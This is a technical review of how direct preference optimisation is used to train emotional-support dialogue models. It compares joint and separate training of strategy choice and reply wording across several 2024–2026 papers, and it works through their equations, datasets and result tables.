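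How much credit a strategy deserves depends on the model's skill and on $\beta$. If the reference model wrote A's excellent reply more than about 27% of the time, the optimum would favour A. It would also favour A at any $\beta$ below about 0.46, because a low $\beta$ penalises departures from the reference model less, so the model can learn to write the excellent reply nearly every time. Zhao and colleagues used values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.7 for different models. Even with the same preference data, then, which strategy is best depends partly on a training setting.

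### Where real data fall short

The first condition, coverage, is the hardest to meet. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), even with an infinite supply of pairs from a fixed source, DPO converges to the optimum only if the pairs sufficiently cover the replies that the optimal model might write. The paper argues that a dataset collected in advance is unlikely to provide this coverage. If the data in the example only compare A's excellent reply with B's decent one, A wins 73% of the time, and the data contain no evidence that the model usually fails at A.

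*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) turns the requirement into a bound. If $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error in the model's reward differences, on pairs drawn from the reference model, the expected reward falls short of the optimum by at most the order of

$$C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

where $C$ limits how many times more likely any other model could make an output than the reference model does. A single reply with a reference log-probability of −40 forces $C$ above $10^{17}$, so the bound promises nothing useful for text. This is a worst case. Models generalise between similar replies, and the real shortfall is surely far smaller, but the guarantee doesn't say how small. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) notes that online methods, which collect fresh comparisons during training, need only local coverage.

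A limited model causes a different failure. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) confirms that DPO, given infinite data and perfect optimisation, recovers the true optimum when the model can represent it. When it cannot, *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that DPO can leave a model with a lower expected reward than it had before training. The paper's example has three outputs and unlimited Bradley-Terry data, and comparing the first two outputs much more often than the other pairs turns the bad result into the desired one. If this carries over to dialogue, the proportion of each kind of pair matters as well as the variety, so doubling the share of pairs with different strategies may produce a different model even when every label is correct.

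A judge that always picks the better output breaks the Bradley-Terry assumption, as in the earlier reply-length examples. We can then no longer tell from the data how large any reward gap is. DPO can keep lowering its loss by widening the gaps, and in the example, multiplying all the rewards by 2.2 is enough for A to overtake B. Datasets that label pairs by a fixed scoring rule have this problem.

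Finally, training stops before it reaches the optimum. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked how much each token contributes to the reward implied by a DPO model's probabilities. The top fifth of tokens at earlier checkpoints had only limited overlap with the top fifth at the end of training. How the margin divides between strategy and response may therefore depend on when the developer stops training.

### Chain-of-Strategy Optimization

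Zhao and colleagues' Chain-of-Strategy Optimization (CSO) addresses coverage by generating many alternative turns for each dialogue. They argue that ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good replies, gives the model no indication of why another strategy would be wrong. CSO generates examples of wrong strategies using Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising continuations in more depth than poor ones. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, performs every role in the search.

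1. The search starts from a dialogue in ExTES, a synthetic collection of support conversations. At each supporter turn, GPT-4o-mini scores eight strategies for how well they suit the moment, and each strategy becomes a branch.
2. The search picks a branch by adding its average reward so far to a bonus, which is larger for strategies with high scores and few visits.
3. GPT-4o-mini writes a supporter reply that uses the strategy, answers it as the seeker, and continues the conversation for several turns with the top-scoring strategy each time.
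4. A judge prompt scores the supporter's turns from 0 to 4 on empathy ($E$), information ($I$), human-likeness ($H$) and strategy ($S$). The reward for a turn is $(E+I+H+7S)/10-3$. The average over the simulated turns updates the value of every branch that led there.
5. Finished conversations whose supporter turns all have a value above 0.5 provide the chosen outputs. Each chosen output forms a pair with every sibling, meaning an alternative at the same point in the dialogue, whose value is below 0.5.

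Strategy makes up 70% of the score, and the threshold corresponds to a weighted average of 3.5 out of 4. For a single turn scored in whole points, a reply with a strategy score of 3 cannot pass, because perfect scores on everything else raise the average only to 3.3. A reply with a strategy score of 4 passes if its other three scores total at least 8 out of 12, so a rejected reply may have had a perfect strategy score and mediocre wording. Averaging over later turns makes these cut-offs less exact, but it also captures where a strategy leads the conversation, which judging one reply would miss.

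The search expanded 100 seed dialogues into 423 and produced ESC-Pro, which has 3,113 chosen supporter turns and 8,157 rejected ones. Sibling replies always use different strategies, so ESC-Pro contains no pairs that differ only in wording. Human evaluators compared 100 of its pairs and judged the chosen reply better on strategy in 61% of comparisons and worse in 15%. On empathy, they judged it better in 46% and worse in 33%. So in about a third of cases, DPO was lowering the probability of the reply that people found more empathetic.

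Individual labels can be odd. In one published example, a woman going through a separation asks how to start healing. The chosen reply, labelled as affirmation, encourages her and recommends self-care and a therapist. Two of the rejected replies are identical invitations to name one small step she could take this week, but one is labelled collaborative planning and the other avoiding judgement. Collaborative planning seems a sensible strategy for someone who has just asked how to begin, yet the pair with that label trains the model away from it.

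The last stage applies DPO to single turns. The context is the conversation so far, with the chosen strategy and reply at every earlier turn. The loss is the ordinary DPO loss on a strategy and its reply together. Zhao and colleagues compared the result with supervised fine-tuning on a subset of ESC-Pro. They trained three open models in two ways, by updating all the weights and with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones.

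| Model and training | Q: untrained | Q: supervised | Q: CSO | B: untrained | B: supervised | B: CSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 29.79 | 30.28 | 33.11 | 1.18 | 2.65 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 29.79 | 31.25 | 34.51 | 1.18 | 2.65 | 1.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 19.84 | 21.73 | 28.78 | 2.47 | 2.34 | 1.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 19.84 | 21.54 | 23.16 | 2.47 | 2.45 | 2.09 |
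| Gemma-2-9B, all weights | 31.31 | 32.52 | 35.61 | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.54 |
| Gemma-2-9B, LoRA | 31.31 | 31.40 | 35.77 | 1.33 | 1.55 | 1.23 |

Strategy accuracy (Q) rose in all six settings, despite the objection that joint pairs harm strategy learning. Preference bias (B) fell in five of them relative to supervised training. The exception is Gemma with all weights trained, where bias rose from 1.29 to 1.54, above the untrained model's 1.33.

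The most striking drop in bias, from 2.65 to 1.11 on Llama, is less of an improvement than it looks. A model can reach the maximum of 2.65 without choosing the same strategy every time. It only has to overuse one strategy sometimes and never miss it when it is the right answer, because that strategy then has wins and no losses. The supervised models probably did something like this, because a model that always chose one strategy could not score above 12.5 on Q. The untrained Llama already had a bias of 1.18, so CSO made little difference compared with that.

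The human evaluation is stronger evidence that joint training does not have to make the wording worse. On 100 samples, three crowdworkers compared replies from CSO with replies from supervised training. CSO won on acceptability by 68% to 20%, on sensitivity to emotional cues by 61% to 22%, and on overall satisfaction by 62% to 19%. These results favour joint DPO over supervised training, but they do not show whether another way of building the pairs would have done better.

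Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the search improved results. For each supporter turn, they generated the rejected reply from a randomly chosen non-preferred strategy. With LoRA on Llama, this gave a Q of 31.79 and a B of 2.65, close to supervised training, so the gain there came from the bad examples found by search. The results on the other models are less clear. On Qwen, random strategies came within 0.3 points of CSO on Q and did better on the weighted score, Q_W (32.97 against 32.26). On Gemma, they gave a Q of 29.86, below even the untrained model, but matched CSO's bias of 1.22.

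Pairing may matter less than having labelled good and bad turns. When Zhao and colleagues replaced DPO with KTO, which learns from single outputs marked good or bad, bias was lower in five of the six settings. Accuracy was higher in only two, both on Gemma, with the best score at 39.73.

CSO also departs from the joint-optimum argument, which judges a strategy by how well the model in training can carry it out. In ESC-Pro, GPT-4o-mini writes the alternative replies, so the search measures how well each strategy works when that model uses it. A smaller model may learn to prefer a strategy that it can't yet word as well, which is the mistake of choosing A in the example.

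### Labelling whole replies by effect or fit

Other systems leave the strategy out of the label. *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* (Kim, Mok and colleagues, 2025) describes a supporter model meant to strengthen a seeker's personal values, such as self-direction or benevolence. At each turn, one component predicts which values to encourage, and another drafts a suggested reply. Both learned from support conversations on Reddit. The supporter model then decides whether to use the suggestion, chooses a strategy and writes its own reply.

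For the preference data, the supporter produces two candidate replies at each turn, one that uses the suggestion and one that does not. A simulated seeker continues the conversation after each. The reward of a reply $u_t$ at turn $t$ counts how often the targeted values appear in what the seeker says afterwards:

$$R(u_t) = \sum_{k=1}^{h} \gamma^{k-1} N_{t+k}$$

$N_{t+k}$ is the count $k$ turns later, $h$ is the number of turns considered, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of later turns. The best configuration used $h=3$ and $\gamma=1$, which gives an unweighted total over three turns, and kept a pair only if the two totals differed by more than 2. For example, if the seeker expresses the targeted values five times after one reply and twice after the other, the first reply becomes the chosen output. The filter left 3,301 training samples.

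Labeling pairs this way requires no theory of which strategy is right. If the simulator is realistic, a large difference in reward is evidence that one whole reply worked better than the other in the same conversation. It does not show why, because the strategy, the borrowed content and the wording can all differ between the candidates. The strategy can differ because the model picks it after deciding whether to use the suggestion. The total reward also credits a reply for values that the seeker expresses two or three turns later, after the supporter has spoken again. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations deliberately varied only the use of the suggestion, and that the choice of strategy may also matter.

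The measured benefit of the DPO stage was small. GPT-4o-mini's overall rating of the supporter rose from 4.80 to 4.87 out of 5. The seeker's estimated distress fell from 1.86 to 1.75, but the difference was not statistically significant. A version that rewarded positive emotions instead of values won about half of its comparisons with the original on value reinforcement (49% from the seeker's perspective and 51% from the supporter's). This suggests that the preference pairs did not clearly separate value reinforcement from other effects.

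Ye, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Generic Empathy to Personalized Emotional Support*, label replies by how well they fit the person seeking support. They first fine-tune a model on ESConv. The model replies to a seeker, infers the seeker's personality, situation and emotions from the dialogue, and rewrites its reply to fit them. The rewrite becomes the chosen reply and the original becomes the rejected one. After training on these pairs, the model generates new pairs for another round.

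To keep training stable, Ye and colleagues add a supervised loss on the chosen reply $y_w$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \gamma \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x), \qquad \beta = 0.1,\ \gamma = 1$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight of the supervised loss, which counters the tendency of both outputs to become less likely together. In the earlier example, the DPO loss drops by about 0.57 but the supervised loss rises by 5, so the combined loss penalises the change. However, the supervised loss does not make the label more specific, because it raises the probability of the entire chosen reply, including any weak strategy or clumsy phrase in it.

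The rewriting prompt instructs the model to name the weaknesses of its first attempt, such as its tone, empathy or relevance, and to explain how to fix them. The training pair omits this more specific information and records only which reply is preferred. The procedure also assumes that the rewrite is better, without a separate judge to compare the two. In a check of the data, the chosen replies were more relevant to what the seeker had said, so relevance is probably part of what the model learns.

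Graduate students who chatted with two versions at once preferred the model from each round to the fine-tuned starting model. GPT-4o scored 100 replies from each model, and the overall score rose from 2.62 for the starting model to 3.08 after one round and 3.22 after two. Coherence rose from 4.28 to 4.84 after the first round but fell to 4.54 after the second. Both rounds combined the preference loss with the supervised loss, so the gains may come as much from imitating better replies as from the comparisons.

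Generating fresh pairs in each round brings this system closer to the online setting, where local coverage is enough. The trained model also writes the rejected replies itself, so they reflect its own weaknesses, which GPT-4o-mini's replies in ESC-Pro can't do reliably. However, the same model also rewrites nearly all the chosen replies, so a strategy it never uses will rarely appear in either the chosen or the rejected replies.

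## Training strategy and response separately

A developer can't tell from a single margin which of its two terms has grown. One remedy is to use two models: a strategy planner that picks a strategy based on the dialogue, and a response generator that writes the reply based on the dialogue and that strategy. Each model learns from its own preference pairs, so no label has to cover both decisions. DecoupledESC applies this design, called separate DPO, to emotional support. Zhang and colleagues published the paper at EMNLP in November 2025 and revised it in January 2026.

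### The case for two models

Zhang and colleagues start from the errors that remain after supervised fine-tuning. They trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on ESConv and compared the replies with FailedESConv, a companion set of 196 unsuccessful support conversations. The same errors appeared in both: mismatched strategies, lack of empathy, early changes of emotional tone, stock phrases and misread emotions.

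The model's bias toward certain strategies also persisted. In four random samples of 500 test turns each, the model chose to ask a question 120 to 135 times, compared with 93 to 110 in the human labels. It chose affirmation 49 to 56 times, compared with 74 to 89. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this consistency that the bias comes from the model rather than from sampling. They are probably right, but the test set has only about 1,480 supporter turns, so the four samples must overlap and are not independent.

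They give two reasons why joint DPO had not fixed this. The first is "entangled data". Existing datasets tie each strategy to one response, which makes it hard to build a rejected output that is bad only in the intended respect. The second is "optimization ambiguity", the harm they attribute to rejected PsNr and NsPr outputs.

DecoupledESC also draws on James Gross's 2015 extended process model of emotion regulation, in which a person identifies an emotion that needs regulating, selects a way to regulate it, and implements that choice. The planner in DecoupledESC corresponds to selection and the generator to implementation.

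The analogy supports choosing a strategy before wording the reply. But a joint model that writes a strategy marker before its reply also follows that order, and Gross's account does not imply that a system should learn the two skills in separate sets of weights. The mapping is also incomplete. DecoupledESC has no separate model for identification, and Zhang and colleagues built no pairs for misread emotions, which seem the closest of the five errors to a failure of identification.

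Predicting the strategy apart from the reply is an older idea. Wan, Labeau and Clavel (2024) argued for it in *EmoDynamiX*, mainly for transparency and control. When a language model plans implicitly, a developer can't inspect why it chose a strategy. With a separate planner, the developer can rule out strategies that don't suit the context and upgrade the generator without rebuilding the planner.

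EmoDynamiX predicts only the strategy. RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, encodes the text of the recent dialogue. The system also builds a graph with one node per turn. A supporter's node holds the strategy used, a seeker's node holds an estimate of the emotion, and the edges record how turns relate, for instance when one elaborates on another. An empty node for the next turn gathers information from the earlier nodes, and a classifier combines the result with the encoded text to give each strategy a probability. A developer can use the weights that link the empty node to earlier turns to trace which turns influenced the decision.

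A recogniser assigns each message probabilities for seven categories (six basic emotions and neutral). The seeker's node in the graph is the average of seven learned vectors, weighted by those probabilities. A message scored as 60% sad and 30% afraid is therefore represented as both, so a small error by the recogniser does less harm than a single wrong label would.

Wan and colleagues trained a strategy classifier without preference pairs. Their loss penalises a low probability for the human-labelled strategy and weights mistakes on rare strategies more heavily, which directly counters preference bias. They report higher F1 scores and lower bias than earlier systems on two datasets. Their classifier is a natural alternative to a planner trained with DPO. With only eight strategies, a strategy pair adds little to the human label, because the chosen strategy is that label and the rejected one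 is the model's own wrong guess. Zhang and colleagues compared their planner with prompted and fine-tuned language models, but not with a classifier of this kind.

### Turning a model's errors into pairs

Zhang and colleagues call their way of collecting pairs Inferential Preference Mining, and the resulting dataset IPM-PrefDial. The rejected outputs come from the fine-tuned models and the chosen ones from ESConv's human supporters.

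1. The fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models generate outputs for ESConv dialogues.
2. Three psychologists label representative examples of the five errors and explain each judgement. Their examples go into the prompt of a language model, which labels the rest.
3. If the fault is a mismatched strategy, the human's strategy and the model's strategy become a pair for the planner. The pair contains no response.
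4. For the generator, the fine-tuned model receives the human's strategy and writes several responses. A response that lacks empathy, changes the emotional tone too early or relies on stock phrases forms a pair with the human's response.
5. A filter keeps a response pair only if the human reply has none of these three wording errors and the rejected reply clearly has at least one.

| Why the output was rejected | Pairs from Qwen | Pairs from Llama | Total |
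|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy mismatch | 10,651 | 10,719 | 21,370 |
| Lack of empathy | 2,288 | 2,083 | 4,371 |
| Early emotion shift | 1,814 | 1,786 | 3,600 |
| Stock phrases | 1,939 | 1,977 | 3,916 |

The last three rows add up to the 11,887 response pairs.

The number of strategy pairs suggests that "mismatch" mostly means disagreement with the human label. ESConv has 14,763 supporter turns in the version Zhang and colleagues used, and each model supplied about 72% as many strategy pairs. A supervised planner with a weighted F1 of about 27 would disagree with the labels roughly that often. If "mismatch" does mean this, many rejected strategies were reasonable alternatives that the human supporter happened not to choose.

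The response pairs mix fewer attributes than ordinary preference pairs because both replies answer the same message under the same strategy label. But replies with the same label can still use different strategies. In one published pair, a depressed seeker has stopped writing, although it used to help. The preferred reply, from the human supporter, suggests writing again and showing the pages to someone trusted. The rejected reply describes how helpful the supporter finds writing. Zhang and colleagues classify the rejected reply's flaw as lack of empathy, but the first reply makes a suggestion and the second is self-disclosure. The strategy markers would cancel in the loss, but training on the different wording would still teach the generator to prefer suggestions over self-disclosure.

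The error label can also leave out the main difference between the rejected reply and the human one. For example, a seeker who has lost a job asks how the supporter got through the same thing, and whether savings helped. The rejected reply tells the seeker to focus and make a plan. It is labeled "early emotion shift" because it gives advice without first acknowledging the distress. The human reply answers the question, mentioning savings and research into starting a business, but it doesn't acknowledge the distress either.

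GPT-4.1-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, scored a sample of 100 response pairs. The chosen replies scored higher than the rejected ones on every measure. In the Qwen pairs, they averaged 3.20 against 2.41 on empathy, 2.95 against 2.32 on helpfulness and 3.52 against 3.09 on professionalism, with a smaller gap in fluency. So the response pairs still mix several attributes of the wording, although they no longer mix wording with the choice of strategy marker.

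### Two losses in place of one

Both models first learn from ESConv by supervised fine-tuning, the planner on strategies and the generator on responses given the human's strategy. Each then has a DPO stage. With $\pi_P$ for the planner and $\pi_G$ for the generator, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_P = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta_P\left[\log\frac{\pi_P(s_w\mid x)}{\pi_{P,\text{ref}}(s_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_P(s_l\mid x)}{\pi_{P,\text{ref}}(s_l\mid x)}\right]\right)\right]$$

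$$\mathcal{L}_G = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta_G\left[\log\frac{\pi_G(a_w\mid x,s)}{\pi_{G,\text{ref}}(a_w\mid x,s)} - \log\frac{\pi_G(a_l\mid x,s)}{\pi_{G,\text{ref}}(a_l\mid x,s)}\right]\right)\right]$$

The planner's margin contains only a strategy term, and the generator's margin contains only a response term, computed for two responses that follow the same strategy $s$.

When each term has its own loss, a gain in one no longer masks a decline in the other. For example, strategy and response terms of (2, 0) and (3, −1) both give a joint loss of 0.127, but their separate losses total 0.82 and 1.36. An even split of (1, 1) gives a lower total of 0.63.

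The generator's loss is not new, though. Suppose a joint model trains on a pair whose outputs share a strategy, $(s, a_w)$ against $(s, a_l)$. The strategy term is zero, as the algebra of the margin showed, so

$$m = m_s + m_r = 0 + \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_w\mid x,s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w\mid x,s)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_l\mid x,s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l\mid x,s)}\right]$$

This is the generator's margin with the joint model in place of $\pi_G$, and the loss and gradient weight are also the same. DecoupledESC therefore trains its generator on the same kind of comparison, PsPr against PsNr, that Zhang and colleagues blame for harming joint DPO. Separation changes which weights the update can change. The generator does not choose the strategy, so an update to its wording cannot disturb that choice.

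Separate training also allows different settings for each decision. Zhang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5 for the planner and 0.2 for the generator and the joint model. A strategy margin of 2 requires multiplying the odds of the chosen strategy against the rejected one by $e^4$, about 55, when $\beta$ is 0.5, and by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, when it is 0.2. The planner can therefore lower its loss substantially while staying much closer to its supervised starting point than it could at 0.2.

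Their learning rates, which control the size of each update, differ even more. The planner's rate was a fourteenth of the joint model's on Qwen and about a sixth on Llama. A developer could tune a joint model's settings for choosing the strategy or for wording the response, but would normally have to use the same settings for both. This is a practical argument for using two models. The published comparison of joint and separate DPO therefore varies the settings as well as the number of models.

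A planner trained separately from the generator does not learn how well the generator can carry out a strategy, whereas an ideal joint model would. Its preference pairs train it to agree with a human supporter, who may have been good at disclosures that the generator writes badly. The generator is trained with strategies chosen by human supporters, but in use it receives the planner's strategies, which usually differ from the human choices.

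### What each kind of pair did to a joint model

Zhang and colleagues tested their account of mixed pairs by training joint models on different combinations of pairs. All the models were trained on PsPr outputs paired with NsNr outputs. Some were also trained on pairs with PsNr outputs, NsPr outputs or both on the rejected side. GPT-4.1-mini then gave 100 test replies from each model a score out of 5.

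| Model | Rejected outputs | B | Q_W | Q | Fluency | Professionalism | Empathy | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (supervised only) | 0.31 | 24.89 | 20.27 | 3.30 | 2.61 | 2.29 | 2.12 |
| Qwen | NsNr | 0.26 | 25.60 | 21.69 | 3.31 | 2.64 | 2.34 | 2.15 |
| Qwen | NsNr, PsNr | 0.30 | 22.81 | 18.76 | 3.50 | 2.73 | 2.53 | 2.25 |
| Qwen | NsNr, NsPr | 0.29 | 22.91 | 18.63 | 3.19 | 2.54 | 2.17 | 2.13 |
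| Qwen | All three | 0.30 | 22.25 | 18.97 | 3.47 | 2.67 | 2.36 | 2.23 |
| Llama | None (supervised only) | 0.26 | 24.54 | 19.97 | 3.31 | 2.52 | 2.22 | 2.06 |
| Llama | NsNr | 0.22 | 26.69 | 21.76 | 3.45 | 2.69 | 2.38 | 2.22 |
| Llama | NsNr, PsNr | 0.29 | 23.82 | 19.71 | 3.48 | 2.68 | 2.45 | 2.26 |
| Llama | NsNr, NsPr | 0.22 | 25.20 | 21.07 | 3.49 | 2.65 | 2.22 | 2.15 |
| Llama | All three | 0.28 | 24.00 | 19.89 | 3.41 | 2.79 | 2.41 | 2.28 |

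The wording scores fit the algebra well. Adding PsNr pairs, which train only the wording, raised empathy from 2.34 to 2.53 on Qwen and from 2.38 to 2.45 on Llama. Adding NsPr pairs, which penalise good wording, cut empathy to 2.17 and 2.22. Helpfulness moved in the same directions. With only 100 replies per model, a change of 0.07 is weak evidence by itself, but chance is a less likely explanation because the two models agree. Adding both kinds of pair left empathy close to its score with neither.

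The effect on strategy is harder to explain. On Llama, adding PsNr pairs to the NsNr pairs raised preference bias from 0.22 to 0.29 and cut Q from 21.76 to 19.71, while adding NsPr pairs left bias at 0.22 and reduced accuracy less. Zhang and colleagues predicted this pattern. On Qwen, however, each addition lowered Q by roughly three points. The sampling error on Q_W is a little over one point for a test set of this size, so the drops of nearly three points are probably real, but Llama's drop of 1.5 after adding NsPr pairs may not be.

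Their explanation, a penalty on the good strategy itself, fails because the strategy terms cancel. The harm has to come by another route.

**Dilution.** Adding PsNr pairs reduces the share of pairs that teach strategy choice. Under plain gradient descent this would hardly matter, because one pass through the data would still include every NsNr pair once. It matters more with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each update according to the size of recent gradients. But dilution can't explain why both models fell below their supervised starting points, since a weaker signal should leave a model somewhere between that point and the result with NsNr pairs alone. Qwen ended well below its starting point, with a Q_W of 22.81 against 24.89, and Llama ended slightly below its own, with more bias.

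Because strategy and wording share the same weights, an update to the wording can also shift the choice of strategy. When both responses in a pair use the same strategy, the loss doesn't oppose this shift. Suppose an update changes the wording by 10 units of log-probability, which gives a margin of 2 at $\beta = 0.2$, and also raises the log-odds of asking a question by 0.5. The side effect is a twentieth the size of the intended change, but it raises the share of responses that ask a question from 21% to about 30%. Zhang and colleagues did find that models trained with joint DPO relied heavily on questions.

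This mechanism could also explain the result on Qwen, where NsPr pairs ought to have helped because their strategy term favours the right strategy. The response term can supply much of the margin, and its side effects could outweigh what the model learns about strategy.

Every DPO model trained for one pass, so a larger dataset meant more updates and more time for side effects to build up. If the number of updates alone explained the differences in accuracy, the models trained on all three kinds of pair should have been the least accurate. On Llama, that model did slightly better than the one with only PsNr pairs added. On Qwen, it had the lowest Q_W but not the lowest Q. Extra updates may still have contributed, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how many pairs of each kind they used, so the numbers of updates can't be compared.

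Shared weights seem the most likely main cause, though the extra updates may have made the problem worse. One could test this directly by training joint models on equal numbers of pairs and recording how the probability of each strategy changes on held-out dialogues. The original explanation could still be partly right if the joint outputs named the strategy after the reply, or if some PsNr outputs used a suitable strategy that differed from the human's.

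Zhang and colleagues conclude that a joint model has two objectives and can't reach the best result on both by using all the preference data. Their conclusion fits these eight DPO runs, where the best empathy score on each model came from adding PsNr pairs and the best strategy scores came from leaving them out.

### Joint and separate models compared

The main comparison uses the joint models trained on all three kinds of pair.

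| Model | Training | B | Q_W | Q | Fluency | Professionalism | Empathy | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Joint DPO | 0.30 | 22.25 | 18.97 | 3.47 | 2.67 | 2.36 | 2.23 |
| Qwen | Separate, supervised | 0.27 | 26.94 | 21.37 | 3.93 | 2.72 | 2.40 | 2.11 |
| Qwen | Separate DPO | 0.22 | 27.09 | 21.77 | 3.99 | 2.90 | 2.54 | 2.02 |
| Llama | Joint DPO | 0.28 | 24.00 | 19.89 | 3.41 | 2.79 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
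| Llama | Separate, supervised | 0.23 | 26.03 | 21.36 | 3.87 | 2.74 | 2.39 | 1.95 |
| Llama | Separate DPO | 0.15 | 27.10 | 22.94 | 3.81 | 2.73 | 2.64 | 2.17 |

Separate DPO had less preference bias than joint DPO on both models, 0.22 against 0.30 and 0.15 against 0.28. It also chose strategies more accurately and scored higher on fluency and empathy. The split models already did better on strategy before their DPO stage, so preference training doesn't account for the whole gap.

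All these bias scores are far below those that Zhao and colleagues reported for Chain-of-Strategy Optimization, where the trained Llama models scored 1.11. The gap doesn't show that one method is better, because the training data differed. Zhao and colleagues trained on synthetic conversations, while Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on ESConv and tested on held-out ESConv dialogues, so supervised training alone had taught their models roughly the human mix of strategies.

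Before training, splitting the task into two prompts helped Qwen but not Llama. Qwen's Q rose from 8.06 to 12.07, while Llama's fell from 14.09 to 7.67 and its bias rose from 1.03 to 1.62.

Separate DPO scored lower on helpfulness, with 2.02 against 2.23 on Qwen and 2.17 against 2.28 on Llama. It also scored lower on professionalism on Llama, with 2.73 against 2.79, but that difference is too small to matter. The lower helpfulness scores may be related to the scoring instructions, which define helpfulness partly by the number of recommendations in a reply. A planner that stops overusing suggestions would lose points under that definition even if its choices suited the seeker better.

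Human judges did not see the same decline. Three licensed psychology experts compared replies from separate and joint DPO, both on Llama, for 100 samples, and preferred separate DPO on all four qualities, including helpfulness and professionalism. Zhang and colleagues measured the experts' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and they take the result as support for the judgements. An earlier version of the paper used 20 psychology students and 20 samples, with the same outcome. The experts' judgements are the better evidence here, though they cover only one of the two base models.

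The replies remain weak in absolute terms. Zhang and colleagues had a language model check replies for the psychological errors they began with, and at most 27% of the replies from separate DPO were free of error, about seven percentage points above the average for the supervised models. Some of the remaining errors may reflect a strict checker, and a comparison with human replies would help to settle that. The checker also uses the same definitions of error that Zhang and colleagues used to build the training pairs, which probably raises the trained models' scores a little.

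The planner seems weaker than the generator. In a further test, the generator received the human supporter's strategy instead of the planner's.

| Model, after separate DPO | Source of the strategy | Fluency | Professionalism | Empathy | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Planner | 3.99 | 2.90 | 2.54 | 2.02 |
| Qwen | Human supporter | 3.77 | 3.26 | 2.75 | 2.67 |
| Llama | Planner | 3.81 | 2.73 | 2.64 | 2.17 |
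| Llama | Human supporter | 3.94 | 3.44 | 2.90 | 2.73 |

Helpfulness rose by 0.65 on Qwen and 0.56 on Llama, several times the difference between joint and separate DPO. Part of this gain may be an artefact of the scoring, because GPT-4.1-mini was given the human reply as a reference, and a response that uses the human's strategy is likely to resemble that reply.

The same test gives the clearest evidence that the response pairs work. When given the human's strategy, the generator scored higher after DPO than after supervised training on all four qualities and on both models. Empathy, for example, rose from 2.51 to 2.75 on Qwen and from 2.71 to 2.90 on Llama. Since the strategy was the same before and after DPO, these gains must come from the wording.

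## Building pairs that differ in one respect

DecoupledESC's generator has the same loss as a joint model trained on two replies that share a strategy. A developer who thinks the problem is pairs that differ in several respects at once could therefore keep one model and change its training data. Researchers have tried building pairs with fewer differences, rewriting a pair's prompt, adding pairs that differ only in something irrelevant, and replacing pairs whose attributes conflict.

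### Strategy pairs first, then execution pairs

Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, train one model in two phases, first on choosing a strategy and then on carrying it out well. They tested the method on mathematics, programming and causal reasoning, not on dialogue. The problem has the same structure, because a model can solve a maths problem step by step or by working backwards, and it can do either well or badly.

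1. A model attempts each of 450 maths problems eight times, following a different strategy prompt each time.
2. A judge model, Qwen 2.5 7B, gives every solution a score between 0 and 1 for correctness, efficiency and coherence.
3. Phase 1 pairs the highest-scoring solution with each of the other seven, which gives 3,150 pairs.
4. The model gets up to five rounds to repair any solution that scored below 0.4, with an instruction to keep the original strategy.
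5. Phase 2 pairs better and worse solutions that use the same strategy, typically a repaired solution against its original. This phase has 2,680 pairs.

The argument for Phase 1 is about wasted gradient. If a developer trained on every pair that $K$ strategies can form, the best strategy would appear in only a small share of them:

$$\frac{K-1}{K(K-1)/2} = \frac{2}{K}$$

With eight strategies, only 7 of the 28 possible pairs include the best one. The other 21 rank strategies that the model shouldn't use for this problem, and Mohsin and colleagues argue that these pairs dilute the training signal. The researchers also call the signals conflicting, because the second-best strategy is rejected when paired with the best but preferred when paired with the third-best.

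Counting wins gives an idea of how large the effect could be. At the start of training, every pair has the same gradient weight, so each solution is pushed in proportion to its wins minus its losses. Training on all 28 pairs gives the eight solutions relative pushes of 7, 5, 3, 1, −1, −3, −5 and −7. Training on only the seven Phase 1 pairs gives the best solution 7 and every other solution −1. The gap between the best and second-best solutions is therefore 8 instead of 2, with a quarter of the pairs.

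That is an advantage early in training, but the 28 labels don't contradict each other, because a single ranking satisfies all of them and DPO can fit it. The narrower set also depends more on identifying the best strategy correctly. Each strategy gets only one initial attempt, so if two strategies suit a problem equally well and one attempt contains an arithmetic slip, Phase 1 pushes one strategy up by 7 and the other down by 1. Using all the pairs could have pushed both up, by 7 and 5. Phase 1 pairs are still mixed pairs, because the solutions differ in execution as well as strategy.

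The recipe also applies to the seeker who asks what the supporter does to stay motivated. In this illustration, Phase 1 would generate one reply for each of ESConv's eight strategies and pair the self-disclosure with each of the other seven. One of those seven might be the warm question (NsPr), in which case training would make the model less likely to word a question well when it asks one. Phase 2 would pair the warm self-disclosure with the curt one, and the warm question with "Why can't you get motivated?" Both replies in each pair use the same strategy, so the strategy terms cancel. The second pair would also undo some of the damage to the model's questions. DecoupledESC's response pairs can't do that for this turn because they use only the human supporter's strategy.

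The published counts do not match this description of Phase 2. Each strategy has only one original solution per problem, so two originals must use different strategies. Yet 1,989 of the 2,680 Phase 2 pairs (74%) consist of two originals, and one of the most common pairings is a numerical solution with a step-by-step one. Most of Phase 2 therefore seems to compare strategies as well as execution.

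Mohsin and colleagues measured the results of Phase 1 alone. The table shows the share of problems solved by four of their models, averaged over three test sets from the same sources as the training problems.

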